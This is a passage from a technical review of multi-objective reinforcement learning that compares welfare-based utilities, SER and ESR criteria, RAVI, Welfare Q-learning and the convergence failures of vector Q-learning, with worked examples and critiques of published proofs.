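Policies that ignore the past can therefore do very badly. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes a task with n objectives in which every stationary policy has an expected Nash welfare of at most 1/n, while a policy with memory gets 1. A similar gap arises in a task with one state and n steps, where each of n actions gives one unit of a different objective. The Nash welfare is 1 if the agent takes every action exactly once, and 0 otherwise. An agent with memory can always take each action once. The best stationary policy picks each action with equal probability and succeeds with probability n!/nⁿ, which is 1/2 for two objectives and 2/9 for three.

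### Optimising action frequencies

Under SER, the utility depends only on the action frequencies, so the designer can search over those instead of solving a Bellman equation. Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan (2022), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Non-Linear Scalarization*, do this for long-run average rewards. Write d(s, a) for the share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The problem is to maximise

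u( Σ d(s, a) r¹(s, a), …, Σ d(s, a) rᴷ(s, a) )

where rᵏ is the reward for objective k. The shares must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves:

Σ d(s′, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a)

The left-hand sum is over actions, and the right-hand sum is over states and actions. If u is concave, meaning that the utility of an average is never below the average of the utilities, this is a convex optimisation problem. Every local optimum is then a global optimum, and standard methods solve the problem in polynomial time. The designer then computes the policy from the frequencies, as in the discounted case.

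The method avoids the error in Gattami and colleagues' algorithm, which balances the objectives separately in each state. In the earlier example with a dry and a wet state, that algorithm takes (4, 4) in both. When the utility is the smaller of the two average rewards, the solution to the frequency problem is to take (10, 0) in the dry state and (0, 10) in the wet state, each in half of all steps, for an average of (5, 5) per step.

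*Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards* (Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2019), an earlier version of this work, explains why the agent needs no memory here. If a run is about to end and one user has received everything so far, a fair scheduler should give the last unit to the other user, which requires remembering past allocations. In a run that never ends, there is always time to restore the balance. The choice between SER and ESR also no longer matters in this setting. Agarwal and colleagues assume that under every stationary policy the agent can get from any state to any other, so the average reward of each run converges to the same vector with probability 1.

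When the transition probabilities are unknown, Agarwal and colleagues learn them by posterior sampling. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models, draws one model from it, solves the frequency problem for that model and follows the resulting policy. It draws a new model once it has tried some state-action pair as often since the last draw as in all the time before. After T steps, the gap between the best utility and the utility of the rewards actually received is at most about

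L K D S √(A/T)

ignoring logarithmic factors. K is the number of objectives, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and L limits how steep the utility can be. D is the diameter, the expected time to travel between the two states that are farthest apart. Halving the gap takes about four times as many steps.

The limit on steepness excludes some popular utilities. The Nash welfare of (x, 1) is √x, whose slope grows without bound as x approaches 0, as does the slope of log x. A designer can use log(x + c) for some positive c instead, but L grows as c shrinks.

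The 2019 proof also contains a step that does not hold as written. The step starts with the absolute difference between the average rewards of the truly optimal policy and the rewards received, then replaces those averages with the averages of the policy for the sampled model. The proof justifies this by noting that the true and sampled models have the same distribution given the data. That allows the replacement in a plain average but not inside an absolute difference, because the sampled policy also generates the rewards. For example, if X and Y are independent fair coins worth 0 or 1, the average of |Y − Y| is 0 but the average of |X − Y| is 1/2. This matters with vector rewards because two policies with nearly equal utility can have very different averages in each objective. The 2022 paper uses a new analysis based on errors in the Bellman equation.

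Solving for frequencies requires a table. For larger problems, researchers adjust the policy's parameters directly, using the chain rule. Write J for the policy's value vector, with components J₁ to J_K:

gradient of u(J) = Σ (∂u/∂J_k) × gradient of J_k

Each update is therefore an ordinary weighted-sum update whose weights are the partial derivatives of the utility at the current value vector. If the utility is log J₁ + log J₂ and the value vector is (2, 8), the weights are 1/2 and 1/8, so the agent gives more weight to the first objective, which has the lower value.

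The weights have to be computed from noisy estimates of J, which biases them. If the true value is 2 and the estimate is 1 or 3 with equal probability, the weight 1/J should be 0.5 but averages 0.67. *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2021) showed that a method with a biased gradient estimate still comes within ε of the best utility after a number of runs proportional to 1/ε⁴. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this to about 1/ε², the best possible rate for a single reward, so halving the error takes four times as much data instead of sixteen. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) moves beyond tables and covers a broader class of problems, in which the utility can be any concave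 function of the frequencies. A weighted sum of objectives is the simplest case.

If the utility strictly increases with each objective, the best policy is always Pareto optimal, as with positive weights. The minimum does not meet this condition because it gives (4, 4) and (4, 9) the same value, so a policy that maximises the smallest average return may be dominated.

### Learning the weights for the worst-off objective

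Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, bring Q-learning back for one concave utility, the smallest average return. Their starting point is that the smallest component of a vector is also its lowest weighted sum, over all non-negative weights that add up to 1. Because frequencies turn the problem into a linear programme, the order of the maximum and minimum can be reversed:

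max over policies of min over w of w·J = min over w of max over policies of w·J

On the right-hand side, the inner problem has an ordinary weighted sum as its objective, so Q-learning can solve it. Its best value, L(w), is convex in w, so the outer problem is to minimize L by descent.

For the dam policies A (10, 0), B (4, 4) and C (0, 10), let w be the weight on irrigation. Then L(w) is the largest of 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). It is lowest at w = 0.5, where it equals 5. This is the best attainable minimum if the operator may toss a coin between A and C. But at that weight a learner that returns a deterministic policy returns A or C, and the minimum under either is 0, so finding the right weights is not enough to find the right policy.

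Park and colleagues illustrate this point with White's one-state example, where the three actions have rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). To obtain a suitable policy, they add an entropy bonus of strength α, as Lu and colleagues do. With equal weights, the resulting policy takes each of the first two actions with probability 1/(2 + exp(−1/(2α))). For γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, this probability is 0.498 and the expected discounted return is about 14.98 for each objective, close to the best possible 15. For α = 1, the policy takes the third action 23% of the time and the expected return falls to 13.8 for each objective.

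Their algorithm alternates between improving the Q-values for the current weights and improving the weights:

1. Update a Q-network on the weighted reward, with the entropy bonus.
2. Make several copies of the network and slightly change the weights for each.
3. Train each copy for one step on its own weights, and read off its estimate of L at the starting state.
4. Fit a straight line to these estimates, move the weights in the direction that lowers L, and adjust them so that they are non-negative and add up to 1.

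The theory covers the two halves of the algorithm separately, and the complete algorithm has no convergence proof. The backup with the entropy bonus is a contraction for fixed weights. The fitted slope approaches the slope of a slightly smoothed L as the number of copies grows, but this result assumes exact values of L at every changed set of weights, and the algorithm gives each copy only one training step.

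Park and colleagues have no formula for L, so they estimate its slope by changing the weights. A vector Q-function would give the slope directly. With the entropy bonus, L(w) is the maximum over policies of w·J plus a term that doesn't contain w. The best policy is unique, so a tiny change in w changes L only through the factor w, and the slope of L is that policy's value vector J. Moving downhill therefore takes weight away from the objectives with high values. An agent that evaluates its current policy with one Q-value per objective already has this vector and doesn't need the copies.

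They tested the algorithm on two main tasks. In Four-Room, a maze with one item of type 1 and three of type 2, it collected an average of 0.96 and 2.88 items respectively, while a network trained on equal weights collected 0.76 and 2.56. Collecting everything is the only Pareto-optimal outcome, so it is also the best outcome under equal weights. The equal-weights network therefore scored lower because it learned less well, and the comparison doesn't show that max-min is better than a weighted sum in principle.

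The other task, a simulated junction with heavier traffic from the north and south, has a real conflict. The rewards are negative and reflect waiting times on the four roads. The worst road's return was −1,455 with learned weights and −2,397 with equal weights, and the standard deviation across roads was 175 instead of 937. The algorithm put 73% of the weight on the two busy roads. When Park and colleagues switched off only the weight updates, the gap between busy and quiet roads widened again, so the learned weights explain much of the improvement. A third network, trained to maximize the average of each run's minimum (ESR), reached −1,837, but the test measured SER.

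### Putting past reward into the state

Under ESR, the agent can't work with average frequencies and needs to know what it has collected so far. For a run of T steps, Peng and colleagues define V(s, R, t) as the best expected utility from state s when the agent has collected the discounted total R and has t steps left. With no steps left, V(s, R, 0) = u(R). Before that,

V(s, R, t) = max E[ V(s′, R + γ^(T−t) r, t − 1) ]

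where the maximum is over actions. The reward no longer appears as a separate term. It changes the total, and the utility applies once, at the end.

The equation holds because any two histories with the same state, R, and time left give the agent the same choices and outcomes. Peng and colleagues prove it by induction on the number of steps left.

Their taxi example illustrates the recursion. A taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three steps left and no discounting. A ride within A gives (1, 0), a ride within B gives (0, 1), and driving between them gives nothing. After a first ride, the taxi is still in A, with a total of (1, 0) and two steps left. Another ride there would bring the total to (2, 0) but leave too little time to serve B, so the final Nash welfare would be 0. Driving to B instead leaves one step for a ride there, which brings the total to (1, 1) and the Nash welfare to 1. The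 best policy is therefore to give a ride the first time the taxi is in A and drive to B the second time, which no deterministic stationary policy can express.

The state has to include time even when the run has no fixed end, because discounting makes later rewards smaller relative to the total so far. Suppose γ is 0.9, the utility is the smaller of the two objectives' totals, and an agent with a discounted total of (2, 0) reaches a state where it can collect a further (4, 4) or (0, 10). After one step, future rewards are multiplied by 0.9, so the final totals would be (5.6, 3.6) or (2, 9), and the agent should take (4, 4). After ten steps, they are multiplied by about 0.35, so the totals would be (3.39, 1.39) or (2, 3.49), and it should take (0, 10).

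For some utilities, one rescaled total can replace the total and the time in tasks without a fixed end. If doubling every objective doubles the utility, as with the minimum and the Nash welfare, then

u(R + γᵗG) = γᵗ u(R/γᵗ + G)

where t is now the number of steps taken. The best action depends only on the state and R/γᵗ. In the example, this is (2.2, 0) after one step and (5.7, 0) after ten. The rescaled total can grow without limit, however, so the state space doesn't become small.

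With the augmented state, the agent can receive a single reward at each step, the change in utility u(R + γᵗr) − u(R). These changes add up to the final utility minus u(0). If the run has a fixed length and there are finitely many possible totals, ordinary Q-learning on the augmented states converges under its usual conditions.

Augmenting the state can greatly increase the number of states. In a task with 10 states, 20 steps and undiscounted rewards of 0 or 1 for two objectives, there are up to 21² = 441 totals, so the table can have 88,200 augmented states instead of 10. Discounting makes this much worse. At γ = 0.5, every sequence of 20 rewards of 0 or 1 has a different discounted sum, so even one objective can have over a million totals.

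### Rounding the total

Peng and colleagues keep the table manageable by rounding each component of the total down to a multiple of α after every step. Their algorithm, reward-aware value iteration (RAVI), works backwards from the last step through every combination of state, rounded total and time left. It requires known transition probabilities, rewards between 0 and 1, and a utility that changes only slightly when the totals change slightly.

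The error is easy to bound. Each step loses less than α per objective, so after T steps the recorded total of d objectives is short by less than Tdα when the shortfalls are added up. Suppose that totals less than δ apart always have utilities within ε of each other. Choosing α = δ/(Td) then keeps the loss of utility below ε. The theorem states that RAVI finds such a policy in time of order

S² A (dT²/δ)ᵈ

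The loop over time adds another factor of about T/(d + 1), which the stated bound omits.

The published proof also has a small gap: it bounds the values in RAVI's table, but the theorem is about the policy's actual results. This is easy to fix if the utility never falls when an objective rises. The agent chooses actions by looking up its rounded total, and its true total is never lower, so its results are at least as good as the values in the table. For other utilities, applying the same rounding bound a second time gives a guaranteed error of 2ε.

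Rounding down can erase late rewards when they are discounted. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 after 22 steps is worth less than 0.1, so it never changes the recorded total. The rewards from then on could add up to nearly 1 without appearing in the table. The theorem accounts for this by requiring a very fine grid. For the utility ln(x₁ + 1) + ln(x₂ + 1), with 100 steps and a permitted error of 1, α would have to be 0.005, which gives about 400 million possible totals for every state. When rewards are whole numbers and there is no discounting, α = 1 causes no rounding error and needs only about 10,000 totals per state.

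When the transition probabilities are unknown, Peng and colleagues combine RAVI with an exploration method that repeatedly tries the least-used action until it has enough data about each state. The number of steps is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions but still exponential in the number of objectives. They prove this but do not test it. They also assume that each action in each state gives a fixed reward vector, since knowing only the average rewards is not enough under ESR.

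### Tests with a taxi and a scavenger

Peng and colleagues tested RAVI on a 15 × 15 grid where a taxi serves two to five queues of passengers in 100 steps. Each queue is one objective. They set α to 1, used no discounting and ran every method from ten random starts. One competitor switches between policies that are each optimal for a single queue and gives each policy an equal share of the time. Another is Fan and colleagues' Welfare Q-learning. The table shows the average Nash welfare.

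| Queues | RAVI | Welfare Q-learning | Switching policies | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 5.34 | 6.41 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 2.80 | 3.46 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 1.12 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0 | 0 |

The learner with equal weights always neglected at least one queue. RAVI and the switching policies were given the transition probabilities, an advantage over Welfare Q-learning, which had to learn from experience. In a second task, an agent had 20 steps to collect resources among enemies, and the utility fell steeply once damage passed a threshold. RAVI scored 3.40, and the next-best method, Welfare Q-learning, scored 1.44.

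RAVI had the highest average in 19 of the 22 combinations of task and utility. The exceptions are puzzling, because no method should beat an optimal planner. With two queues and the smaller objective as the utility, RAVI scored 3.0 and the switching policies scored 4.1. Another of RAVI's results suggests that 3.0 was far from optimal. RAVI scored 5.28 when the utility was a power mean with exponent −10, which can exceed the smaller of two objectives by at most about 7%, so the smaller objective must have been at least 4.9. Unless the grids differed between the two tests, the planner failed to maximise the smaller objective.

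### Why many objectives make the problem hard

The exponential dependence on the number of objectives is probably unavoidable. Fan and colleagues prove that even approximating the best expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable in tabular tasks.

Route planning illustrates why Nash welfare can be hard even to approximate. An agent makes exactly n visits among n towns joined by roads, and each visit gives one unit of that town's own objective. The Nash welfare is 1 if the agent visits every town once, and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-complete. An algorithm that always came within some fixed factor of the optimum would have to find a route whenever one exists, since every other outcome scores 0. No polynomial-time algorithm can do that unless P = NP, even though nothing in the task is random.

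With two objectives, finding the exact optimum can still be hard. Suppose an agent assigns goods one at a time to two people, and each good is worth the same to both. The Nash welfare is highest when the totals are as equal as possible, and deciding whether they can be exactly equal is the partition problem, which is also NP-complete. Rounding works well here because a slightly unequal division has nearly the same Nash welfare. In the task with n towns, however, the number of objectives grows with the size of the problem, and so does the exponent in RAVI's running time.

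SER doesn't have this difficulty. Under SER, an agent can choose at random between routes that each miss some towns and still get a positive average for every objective. The frequency problem remains convex for any number of objectives.

### Welfare Q-learning

Fan and colleagues avoid the large table by keeping one vector Q-value for each ordinary state and action, and they use past reward only to choose actions. They update the Q-values as in vector Q-learning, using the next state's vector with the highest utility.

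After t steps, with a total of R so far, the agent chooses the action with the highest

u( R + γᵗ Q(s, a) )

In their experiments, this learner did better on Nash welfare than weighted sums, mixtures of policies optimal for weighted sums, and the same kind of learner acting without memory. In Peng and colleagues' taxi tests, it did poorly when the utility was the smallest objective, averaging 0.39 with two queues and 0 with four or five.

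The update ignores past reward, so the table can leave out the option that the agent will need. Suppose an agent has collected (0, 10) and there is no discounting. It can take (2, 2) and stop, or move on without reward to a state that offers (1, 1) or (10, 0). Without the past reward, (1, 1) has the higher Nash welfare, so the table stores (1, 1) as the value of moving on. The agent compares totals of (2, 12) and (1, 11), and stops with a Nash welfare of about 4.9. If it had moved on, it would have chosen (10, 0) under its acting rule and reached 10. An agent with an augmented state would find this policy, because its table has a separate entry for arriving with (0, 10).

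### A convergence theorem without a fixed point

Fan and colleagues state that Welfare Q-learning converges and that repeated backups lead to a unique table for any utility function. The two-action version of White's example is a counterexample to the claim about backups when the utility is the minimum, and the same derivation works for the Nash welfare.

With rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) and γ = 0.9, always taking the first action is worth (10, 0). Taking the second action once and then the first forever is worth (9, 1), which raises the Nash welfare from 0 to 3. By symmetry, switching once also improves on always taking the second action. If the two actions tie, the backup still has to copy one of the two vectors, so the same calculation applies.

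From a zero table, the backups settle into a cycle. If they copy the first action's vector in one round, they copy the second's in the next:

| Round | Value of first action | Value of second action | Copied next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | (5.74, 4.26) | (4.74, 5.26) | Second |
| Even | (5.26, 4.74) | (4.26, 5.74) | First |

These are the limiting values, and the labels "odd" and "even" swap if the initial tie is broken the other way. The copied vector alternates between about (4.74, 5.26) and (5.26, 4.74). Both vectors have the same utility, so a designer who watched only the best utility would not notice the cycle.

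This operator has no fixed point, so any proof that it is a contraction must be wrong. As with weighted sums, a small change in the estimates can change which vector is copied.

Sampled updates with a shrinking learning rate behave differently. If the agent updates both actions equally often, the estimates converge to (5.5, 4.5) for the first action and (4.5, 5.5) for the second. Whenever the first action leads, its second component shrinks and the second action's first component grows, until the second action takes the lead. These swings get smaller as the learning rate falls. Each action leads about half the time, so the average copied vector is (5, 5), which gives the first action (1, 0) + 0.9 × (5, 5) = (5.5, 4.5). This limit is not a fixed point, because one exact backup that copied the first action's vector would move the estimates to (5.95, 4.05) and (4.95, 5.05).

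With these estimates, an agent that ignores past reward faces a tie between the two actions at every step, and if it always breaks the tie in the same way, one objective gets nothing. The acting rule of Welfare Q-learning takes past reward into account. After the first action, the agent has (1, 0), and the predicted totals are (5.95, 4.05) for repeating it and (5.05, 4.95) for switching, so it switches. From then on, it always chooses the action that rewards the objective with the lower total. The gap between the totals after t steps is at most 0.9^(t−1), so they approach (5, 5), the best possible result for either utility.

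## How often does vector Q-learning settle on the wrong policy?

In small tests with nonlinear utilities, vector Q-learning settled on the wrong policy anywhere from almost never to every time, depending on the task, the utility and the learning rate. Some errors arise because the optimality criterion depends on information that average return vectors don't contain, and others because the state leaves out information the agent needs. The rest come from inaccurate estimates, and only these become rarer with more data or a smaller learning rate.

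### When an average hides the outcomes

Vamplew and colleagues describe value function interference, in which an agent chooses the wrong action because it averages return vectors before applying a nonlinear utility. In their example, the utility is twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. The first action has two equally likely outcomes, while the second always gives the same vector.

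| | Return vector | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| First action, one outcome | (7, −1, −5) | 14 − 5 = 9 |
| First action, other outcome | (7, −5, −1) | 14 − 5 = 9 |
| First action, average | (7, −3, −3) | 14 − 9 = 5 |
| Second action | (8, −3, −3) | 16 − 9 = 7 |

Under expected scalarised return (ESR), the first action is better because it is worth 9 every time. But the Q-table contains only its average vector, which is worth 5, so the agent takes the second action. That choice is right under scalarised expected return (SER). The error comes from using average vectors for ESR. More data makes the estimate of the average more accurate but doesn't correct this error.

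Vamplew and colleagues ran 100 trials of 500 episodes each for every combination of learning rate and exploration level. All but one of the trials with a learning rate of 0.7 or less ended on the action that is wrong under ESR. Only very high learning rates succeeded, because they keep the estimate close to the latest outcome. If one outcome makes up a share x of the estimate and the other the rest, the estimate's utility is 9 − 16x(1 − x). This exceeds 7 only when x is below about 0.15 or above about 0.85. A learning rate of 0.9 gives the latest outcome at least 90% of the weight, so the first action looks better whichever outcome came last. In larger random tasks, such a high rate would make the estimates too erratic to be useful.

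An augmented state does not help a vector learner here, because the randomness comes after the choice. An agent that receives the change in utility as a single reward avoids the problem, because the rewards it averages are 9 and 9. Vamplew and colleagues suggest this approach, but note that the agent then has no vector values to use for learning several policies or explaining its choices.

### Ties in a task without randomness

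The same error can occur when the environment is deterministic. Suppose an agent starts in state A and can go to B or C. In B it chooses between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), and in C between (8, −3, −3) and (0, −5, −5). There are no other rewards. The best policy is to go to B and take either action, for a utility of 9. But the two actions in B tie, and Q-learning usually breaks ties at random. The estimate for going to B then approaches (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5, so the agent goes to C for a utility of 7.

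The error arises because the estimate mixes the values of two policies when the agent needs the value of one. The choice between SER and ESR does not cause it, since they agree on every deterministic policy here. Under SER, the estimate is correct for an agent that keeps choosing at random in B, but the agent should not choose at random there. Mixing tied vectors does no harm with a weighted sum.

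Vamplew and colleagues compared random tie-breaking with always choosing the lower-numbered of the tied actions. The fixed rule led to the wrong policy in 1,493 fewer trials, almost 30% of the total. Part of this gain could have come from a bias towards B, the lower-numbered choice in A. But always choosing the higher-numbered action, which favours C, still led to the wrong policy in 1,385 fewer trials than random tie-breaking, so most of the improvement came from removing the randomness.

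Even with a fixed rule, most or all trials failed at some settings. Vamplew and colleagues attribute this to changes during learning in which action ranks highest. They started every estimate at (12, 0, 0), which is worth 24, to encourage exploration. Each time the agent tries an action in B, that action's estimate falls and the agent then prefers the other action. As a result, the estimate for going to B moves back and forth between the two vectors.

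Learning rates in the middle of the range did worst. Suppose the estimate for going to B is (7, −1, −5) and the agent then takes the other action there. With a learning rate of 0.1 or 0.9, the new estimate is worth 7.56, which is still more than 7. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new estimate is halfway between the two vectors and is worth 5.

To test this explanation, Vamplew and colleagues made one of the tied actions slightly worse by subtracting a small amount from its first component. Subtracting 0.0001 was enough for almost every trial to reach the best policy at every setting, even with random tie-breaking. The agent needs only enough accuracy to tell the two actions apart, and the subtraction creates a utility gap of 0.0002 between them. With a learning rate of 0.5, the error in the worse action's utility starts at 15 and falls below this gap after about 17 attempts. From then on,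 the better action always has the higher estimated utility, and the estimate for going to B converges to that action's vector.

Exact ties are rare outside hand-built examples, so this failure may be uncommon in tabular Q-learning. Neural networks may be more vulnerable because their preferred actions can keep changing. Vamplew and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Tom Schaul and others that found such changes to be very frequent in deep Q-networks, but did not test their effect on learning with vector rewards.

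### The same error in every estimate

Vamplew and colleagues also tested how much Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values matters for different utilities. They took the ten Pareto-optimal policies of the DST-Mixed version of Deep Sea Treasure and treated each as a single action with a known value vector, so the agent did no learning. For each utility, they drew random weights or thresholds 1,000 times, added an error to every vector and then selected the policy that looked best.

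The study compared a weighted sum with two nonlinear utilities. The thresholded utility equals the treasure if the time penalty stays within a limit, and otherwise equals the time objective. The Chebyshev utility is minus the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, here (20.1, −0.9).

With the same error added to both objectives of every policy, the weighted sum always selected the right policy. The Chebyshev utility sometimes selected the wrong one. The thresholded utility did so often, even when the error was small, and almost always as the error approached 5. Its mistakes also caused larger losses, measured as a share of the largest possible loss.

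These results follow from the shapes of the utilities. Adding δ to every objective raises every weighted sum by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Under the thresholded utility, adding δ has the same effect as loosening the time limit by δ. For example, a policy worth (18.5, −14) exceeds a limit of 13 steps. An error of 2.5 changes its estimated time value to −11.5, which is within the limit, and moves the policy from eighth place to first.

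The Chebyshev utility depends only on a policy's largest weighted shortfall from the ideal, and the error reduces weighted shortfalls more in the objective with the larger weight. Suppose the weights are 0.65 on treasure and 0.35 on time. A policy that falls short by 2 in treasure and 10 in time has a largest weighted shortfall of 3.5. A second policy falls short by 6 and 4, which gives 3.9, so the first policy is better. An error of 2.5 in both objectives reduces these figures to about 2.6 and 2.3, and the agent chooses the second policy. It loses only 0.4 in utility, because the Chebyshev utility changes gradually as the shortfalls change.

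With a single reward, an error of ε in one action's estimated value can make the agent lose at most ε. This limit does not hold when the utility has a threshold. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, give an example with two actions worth (10, 5) and (8.5, 6). The utility is the second component, minus 100 if the first component misses the threshold. The paper gives the threshold as 0.88, which both actions meet, but the example works if the threshold is 8.8. Overestimating the second action's first component by 0.5 then makes that action look worth 6, when it is really worth −94. An agent that chooses it over the first action, which is worth 5, loses 99.

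Vamplew and colleagues also tested errors that differed between policies and objectives. These errors made the results worse for all three utilities, including the weighted sum, and the thresholded utility was still the least reliable. The Chebyshev utility led to more wrong choices than the weighted sum, but when the errors were large it lost slightly less utility relative to the worst case. Because the errors were artificial, the study measures how sensitive each utility is to a given error, not how large the errors would be in practice.

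### What the state has to include

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021), in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*, used Deep Sea Treasure with a time limit of 16 steps to test the effect of ignoring past reward. The best policy collects a treasure worth 50 in 14 steps. Over 20 trials, a learner that accounted for past time converged to this policy, while one that considered only future time collected far less treasure.

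After 13 steps, the submarine can be directly above the treasure worth 50, with another worth 124 six steps away. A learner that ignores the steps already taken compares only those six with the limit of 16, so it goes for the larger treasure and finishes after 19 steps. Its estimates for earlier positions then indicate that going this way breaks the limit, so it settles on a small treasure near the start.

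If rewards are random, the right information to add depends on the criterion. In another test, the first step gives 1 or 3 units of the first objective with equal probability. The agent then chooses among five actions with different trade-offs, and the total for the first objective must reach 4.4. Under ESR, the agent needs to know which reward it received, as it does whenever a threshold applies to each run's total.

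Under SER, a deterministic policy should instead use the expected reward so far, which is 2 regardless of what the agent received. The best such policy always takes an action worth (2.5, 6), for an average total of (4.5, 6). A learner that added up expected rewards found this policy in 19 of 20 trials. In the remaining trial, the first reward happened to average 1.891 over the 1,000 training episodes. The estimated total was therefore 4.391, just below the threshold, so the agent rejected the right action.

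Choosing at random between two of the other actions would give a better average, (4.4, 7.5), but less consistent results. The paper's example is a fishing company that cares about its average catch but would have trouble storing very large catches and disappoint customers after very small ones.

### Episodes that never reach the state

Adding past rewards to the state is not always enough under SER. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* reported this problem in 2020, and later papers study it with a task called Space Traders, in which a ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. The ship can take one of three routes each way, and the mission ends if the ship is lost.

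| Route | A to B: success rate | A to B: average time | B to A: success rate | B to A: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The agent should minimise the average time while completing at least 88% of missions. Because this requirement concerns the share of missions that succeed, SER is the natural criterion. Only three of the nine deterministic policies meet it:

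| Outward route | Return route | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |

The best policy is to fly out directly and return indirectly, but a vector Q-learner with accurate estimates flies out indirectly and returns directly, which is equally safe but slower. At B, the agent always chooses the direct return because it succeeds 90% of the time and is faster than the indirect one. It flies out indirectly because only 81% of missions would succeed if it flew directly both ways.

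At B, the Q-learner compares actions using only the missions that get there. If it flies out directly, one ship in ten never arrives, and a record of the current mission contains no information about those ships. SER, however, applies the utility to the average over all missions. The criterion therefore conflicts with the way Q-learning makes decisions, and better estimates cannot resolve this. Bryce and others identified the same problem in planning algorithms in 2007.

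If the operator may choose policies at random, a simple alternative is to mix two policies. The first teleports out and returns indirectly, with a success rate of 85% and an average time of 8.5. The second takes the indirect route both ways. Using the first for 80% of missions and the second for the rest gives a success rate of 88% and an average time of 11.2. A learner that maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards can find both policies.

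### Four methods on Space Traders

Ding and colleagues tested four methods, with 20 trials of 20,000 episodes each. The learning rate either stayed at 0.01 or fell steadily from 0.01 to zero. The baseline is vector Q-learning with the expected reward so far added to the state. The table shows how many trials ended with the best policy. Most figures come from the 2025 paper, but the constant-rate result for global statistics comes from an earlier version, *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024).

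| Method | Original task, constant rate | Original task, falling rate | Worst result on a variant, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0 | Not tested |
| Reward engineering | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Global statistics | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Policy options | 14 | 20 | 19 |

Reward engineering keeps the baseline algorithm but gives a failed mission −1 for the success objective instead of 0. The required average becomes 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. An agent that flies out directly now reaches B with an expected reward of −0.1. The direct return would add 0.8, for a total of 0.7, which is below the required 0.76, so the agent correctly chooses the indirect return. The method works only if the penalty arrives in time. In one variant of the task, an extra state delays the penalty for failing on the outward trip, so the expected reward at B is 0 again, and all 20 trials ended with the slower policy.

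The global statistics method estimates the probability p of reaching each state and the average return of the episodes that miss it. It rates each action by

p × (reward so far + Q) + (1 − p) × average return of the other episodes

If the ship flies out directly, p is 0.9 at B, so the direct return gets a success rating of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the agent rejects it. Ding and colleagues then changed the travel times so that flying out indirectly and returning directly was best. All 20 trials still ended with a direct outward trip and an indirect return. The statistics include exploratory episodes, in which the ship sometimes takes a dangerous route and never reaches B. If the ship fails to reach B in more than about 2.2% of episodes, the direct return appears to miss the 88% requirement. Gathering the statistics separately, using only the agent's current best policy, did not solve the problem.

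In the policy options method, the agent chooses one of the nine complete policies at the start of each episode and learns that policy's average return vector, so it makes no separate decision at B. With a falling learning rate, the method found the best policy in 59 of 60 trials across the original task and both variants. This is good evidence that local decisions cause the baseline's failure, but the method is impractical for larger tasks. A task with three actions and 20 states has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. Ding and colleagues also discuss K-learning, a 2024 method by Vincent whose values depend on the entire history. It usually finds the best policy, but the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of states.

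### Noise near a threshold

With a constant learning rate, the policy options method found the best policy in 14 of 20 trials on the original task, and in 13 and 10 on the two variants. Because the method makes no local decisions, its failures must come from noisy estimates.

At a constant learning rate of 0.01, noise makes the estimate of a 90% success rate fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. The 88% threshold is only 2 points below 90%, so a policy that meets the requirement appears to miss it about one-sixth of the time. In one trial, a policy with a true success rate of 81% briefly ranked first after several lucky missions in a row.

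Such errors can become permanent if the agent stops exploring. When Vamplew and colleagues tested the baseline in 2021, one agent's estimate for the direct return fell below the threshold after about 13,500 episodes. By then it was exploring too little to try the direct return often enough to correct the estimate, so it settled on the indirect route both ways. Of the 20 trials, 12 ended with the slower 90% policy, four with the indirect route both ways, two with a policy that misses the requirement and one with the best policy. The reported counts add up to only 19.

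A falling learning rate removes most of the noise but cannot correct the baseline's local decisions. In Ding and colleagues' tests, the baseline succeeded once with a constant rate, but only because of noise, and with a falling rate it settled on the slower policy in all 20 trials.

### How far the small examples generalise

One counterexample shows that vector Q-learning has no general guarantee of finding the best policy under SER. But the failure rates are a poor guide to other tasks, because they depend heavily on the numbers chosen. With exact estimates, the baseline chooses the wrong policy in Space Traders when the required success rate is above 76.5% and up to 90%, and the right one for every other requirement. At 95%, for instance, only taking the indirect route both ways qualifies, and the agent finds that policy.

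Ding and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks that combine SER, a nonlinear utility and random transitions. It does not apply to methods that use weighted sums, learn a single ESR reward or work only in deterministic environments. They suggest that earlier researchers may have missed the problem because their benchmarks had little randomness. Three of the four tasks in the first widely used set were deterministic, and in the newer MO-Gymnasium collection the randomness is often limited to the starting state. They expect noise to be a bigger problem for neural networks, whose approximation errors add to the randomness of the environment, but they tested only tabular methods.

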